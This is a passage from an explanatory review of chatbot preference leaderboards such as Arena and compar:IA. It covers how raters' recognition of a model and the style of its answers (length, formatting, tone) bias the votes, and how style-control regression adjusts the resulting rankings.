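People's guesses about the source may depend on how much they like something, whichever question comes first, because they can like it before anyone asks them about it. In the picture test, people judged the source first and named their favorite later. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed a poetry experiment that used the opposite order, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, a person was 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written the poem. These readers were right only 47.3% of the time, partly because they liked the AI's poems better. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that randomized the order for 65 people looking at images and found that it made no difference.

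The order matters more for the vote. A rater who guesses first may then base the vote on the guess. This may have happened in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who found a statistical link between guesses and preferences but don't report its direction. If the rater votes first and the server stores the vote, the question can't affect that vote. It can still affect later ones, because a rater who expects the question will start looking for clues. Webster and colleagues raise a similar worry about asking patients too early, although they also cite research in which the results of assessing blinding six times during a trial were not significantly different from those of assessing it twice. A project that mainly needs good ratings should therefore ask after the vote, and preferably only about the last pair in a session.

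The project must then work out how much of the index comes from liking. One way is to calculate the index separately for the battles the model won and the battles it lost. In the example with the fans of A, the index is 1 when A won and −1 when A lost, because every guess follows the vote. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 raters recognize A and always vote for it, while the other 80 split their votes evenly and guess at random. The index is then 0.33 for the 60 battles A won and 0 for the 40 it lost. An index well below 0 for the lost battles suggests that raters are crediting the better answer to A. When recognition and liking are both present, their effects partly cancel out, so the comparison can reveal the problem but not measure it exactly.

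The heart-scan data allow a similar check. If the cardiologists had credited good estimates to one source, they would have made smaller corrections to the estimates they attributed to that source. They changed the AI's estimates by 3.6 points on average when they thought the AI had made them and by 3.4 points when they thought a sonographer had. For the sonographers' estimates, the averages were 3.8 and 4.0 points, respectively. So their guesses don't seem to have depended on how good they thought the estimates were.

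Webster and colleagues suggest also asking people why they guessed as they did. A patient who suspects the real drug because of a dry mouth has noticed a side effect, while one who suspects it because they feel better may only be reporting that the drug works. Similarly, a rater might say "it always uses that kind of heading" or "it was the better answer". These reasons are worth collecting, but the picture test shows that people who think they are looking only at technical clues may still be influenced by what they like. Readers who said they had mainly looked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands, called their favorites human-made 23.4 points more often, compared with 23.8 points for readers who said they had judged good or creative art to be human.

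Throwing out the votes of everyone who guessed correctly can distort the ranking of the models. Webster and colleagues describe a trial in which vitamin C seemed to help against colds, but patients could taste the difference between the sour vitamin and the sweet placebo. The benefit disappeared among patients who hadn't worked out what they were taking. The taste makes bias a plausible explanation, but some patients may also have guessed that they had the vitamin because they recovered quickly, and leaving them out would hide a real benefit. In the example with the fans of A, throwing out the 70 correct guesses would leave A, the better model, without a single win. Arena's filters for identity leaks avoid this distortion because they remove conversations based on what the user or the model wrote, whichever way the user voted.

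## Removing the cues that give a model away

If raters can recognize a model from its answers, researchers can either change the answers before anyone votes or adjust the ratings afterward. Changing the answers can make models harder to recognize, but raters then judge something other than what the models wrote. Adjusting the ratings avoids this problem but doesn't stop raters from recognizing the models.

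### One prompt or one display for every model

The simplest way to make answers look alike is to give every model the same system prompt, asking for short answers in plain text. The developer of the blind test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o did this, and so did Khan, whose raters were language models. Such a prompt removes headings, bold text and lists, and it reduces differences in length. Readers notice these clues first, but word choice is probably a stronger clue. The classifiers that Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained were much more accurate when they used the frequency of each word than when they used only the answer's length. Accuracy would probably fall with short answers, which contain fewer words, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. A model that ignores the instruction also stands out more, because its answer is the only one with a heading.

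Asking for short answers may make the remaining differences in length matter more. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. When the answers were shorter than the median, a typical difference in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning for the longer answer, compared with 6.3% when the answers were longer than the median. No shared prompt had made those answers short, so the pattern might differ when all the models are asked for short answers.

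The instruction can also change what a model says. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites findings that changes in style can disrupt a model's performance. A model told to be brief may drop a caveat or a step of reasoning that it would normally include. The ratings then partly measure how well each model performs under the instruction.

An interface can instead leave the models unchanged and show every answer as plain text in the same font. Raters still see the wording and length, and they can often guess the formatting, because a list without bullets is still a string of short fragments. Those fragments read badly, which puts models that write for Markdown at a disadvantage. Plain text also removes useful formatting. On coding requests, Zilinskas and colleagues found that code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning, although they sorted the requests with rough keyword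 rules.

Scale AI considered the opposite remedy, prompting models such as o3 to use Markdown where it suited the answer, but decided to show their raw output and correct for formatting in the ranking.

### Deleting names and rewriting answers

A program can delete phrases such as "as a model developed by OpenAI" before raters see an answer. This keeps the vote, whereas Arena discards conversations that leak a model's identity. But deletion doesn't work if the user asked who made the model, because it leaves nothing to compare, and it can ruin a good answer to a question about OpenAI's finances. Replacing the name with a neutral word avoids gaps in the text, but a rater who notices the replacement learns that the model named itself, which is a clue because some models do this far more often than others. Neither method removes cues in the answer's style.

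Reasoning text can also give a model away. In compar:IA's published data, some models' reasoning is in a separate field and some is inside the answer, between tags. Zilinskas and colleagues removed the tagged reasoning before their analysis but couldn't identify untagged reasoning. An interface that relied on tags would also miss untagged reasoning, and raters who saw it would know that they were reading a reasoning model.

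A more drastic method is to have a third model rewrite both answers in one style, which replaces the wording as well as the formatting. Chae and colleagues did this with research proposals to test the effect of labels, but no arena seems to have tried it with human voters. The content can still give a model away, since rewriting keeps the points an answer makes, their order, and any refusal. In Chae and colleagues' story task, a simple program could often identify the model just from the prewritten story elements the model had selected.

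If the comparison includes human text, the project has to rewrite the human text too. Paraphrasing only the AI text does little, since the frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study still recognized most of the paraphrased articles as AI-written.

Having a third model rewrite the responses also loses more of the original than the other methods do. The third model may correct a mistake, introduce one, or make a muddled explanation clear, and raters would credit or blame the original model for the change. The loss matters especially for a poem or a joke, where the wording is most of what the user asked for. The third model may also favor a model from its own company by changing that model's text less. A project could check a sample of rewritten responses for changes in meaning, and ask raters to guess the source with and without the rewriting to see whether it hides the source.

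### Adjusting the ratings for style

Style control leaves the answers as they are and extends the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style:

logit P(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ · (z_A − z_B)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and one unit equals about 174 leaderboard points. z_A and z_B are lists of style measurements for the two answers, such as length and number of headings. γ contains one weight per measurement, and the dot product multiplies each difference between z_A and z_B by its weight and adds the results. A program finds the β and γ values that best fit the votes, and it can separate strength from style because style varies from one answer to the next. β_A − β_B then predicts how A would do against B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

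Arena's first version appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It counted each answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature f, it used the relative difference

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

so that 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. It then rescaled the results to make the weights comparable.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, so a difference of one standard deviation in length was worth about 43 points. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019, or 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

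Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their battles, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Length accounts for 43 of those points. The adjusted lead is 27 points, so A would be expected to win about 54% of battles between answers of equal length.

The table shows how the overall ranks of some models changed in 2024. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
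|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS adjusted its rankings for answer length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Adjusting for formatting helped Opus much more than adjusting for length, so it had probably lost votes mainly because its answers looked plain. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. GPT-4o mini and Opus moved more on hard prompts than they did overall, with GPT-4o mini falling from fourth to eleventh and Opus rising from fourteenth to seventh.

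Chou and colleagues applied the method to models that read images. InternVL2 was the highest-rated model with public weights, which they attribute largely to its style rather than its ability. It ranked seventh at captioning but ninth to twelfth at the seven other kinds of task they examined. Its answers were unusually long for a model of its class, and its rank fell in most categories after the adjustment.

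Length had a weight of 0.46 for captions, worth about 80 points, compared with 0.19, or 33 points, for homework questions. Chou and colleagues suspect that most models describe a picture correctly, so users have little besides style to choose by. Users called both answers bad in 11% of captioning battles and 31% of homework battles, which fits this explanation. But a longer caption may also describe more of the picture, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of detail.

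### How style control has changed

Style control began as an optional view of Arena's leaderboard. It has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the factors it adjusts its rankings for. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks the very negative answers win when users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had customized this Llama model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer.

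Arena has since gone back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search, and has added the corrections for position and for a shared organization. Other leaderboards have adapted the method. Scale AI added a correction for loading time, and its corrections for length, formatting and loading time together moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Weights from one arena may not fit another. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the results blind. The weight for lists was 0.294 in the first round and 0.222 in the second, compared with Arena's 0.031 in 2024. The estimates are rough because they come from 795 and 1,096 votes, but even the lower ends of their 95% intervals are above Arena's figure. The adjustment removed a headline result of the first round, the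 21-point lead of a version trained by NVIDIA over the best agent-trained chatbot.

Compar:IA also applies style control by default. On its live leaderboard on 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without the adjustment and first with it, while Mistral Medium went from second to 28th.

### What the adjustment leaves in the ratings

Style control removes the average effect of the measured features on votes, but not the effect of recognizing a particular model or liking its maker. Voters who always choose a model they recognize do so regardless of its answer's length, so nearly all of the points they add remain in the regression's estimate of that model's strength.

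The problem is worse if the fans recognize the model by its headings. Their votes then look partly like a general liking for headings, which slightly raises the weight for headings. The adjustment then slightly lowers the scores of the fans' favorite and every other model that uses headings.

The weights are averages, so they also fit some votes badly. In compar:IA's data, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning on politics and 15% higher odds on education. The estimates for small subjects are uncertain, but if the gap is real, a single weight corrects too little in politics and too much in education.

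The adjustment covers only the features that were measured. Zilinskas and colleagues added readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary to the usual counts. Variety of vocabulary, which is not among Arena's four original features, was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The figures for bold text and length were 11.0% and 8.3%. With all the features in the regression, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

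Correcting a leaderboard for style does not help a developer who trains a reward model on the votes. The votes still favor whatever style the voters liked, and the reward model will learn to score that style highly unless the developer also adjusts its training.

### Whether style belongs in the rating

Critics of style control can argue that formatting and length are part of what makes an answer good. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may be more complete. LMSYS acknowledges that working through a reasoning question step by step makes a model's answers longer and probably more often correct. Adjusting for length then takes away points the model earned by reasoning well.

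If style were only a bias, removing it should bring a ranking closer to tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement on seven tests. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the index's correlation with the ranking was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The Epoch comparison did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose places changed so much on the live leaderboard.

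Results for one chatbot in RSI Arena also support the critics. After its agent received the first round's votes and three more days of training, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank by 172 points even after the adjustment for length. The 61-token answers probably left out things that users needed, although the extra training may have improved the chatbot in other ways.

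Supporters of the adjustment reply that style is easy to copy. A model can add headings without knowing more, and Chou and colleagues suspect that some developers train their models to write long or attractive answers because voters like them. Raters also don't reliably mark answers down for errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a bias in how they rated answers with factual errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language models used as raters don't correlate with more concrete measures, though this doesn't show that people are equally misled.

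Supporters can also point to longer conversations. In compar:IA's data, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when users voted after one prompt, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. Varied vocabulary kept most of its advantage (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps bold text impresses people at first glance and matters less once they have read more. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions.

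Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, since neither is a definitive measure of quality. Readers can then see which models' ranks depend heavily on the adjustment. This doesn't help a developer who has to choose one set of ratings for training.

An experiment could settle part of the dispute by showing raters the same answer with and without formatting. If the formatted version wins 56% of the time, about 540 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomized trials, but its 2025 work on tone still relied on ordinary votes.

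Even if raters clearly prefer the formatted version, the formatting may not have helped them. To find out, the researchers would also have to give each version to a separate group of readers and test what they understood. If readers of the formatted version found the right information more often or more quickly, its extra votes would reflect a real advantage, and subtracting them would make the ranking worse.
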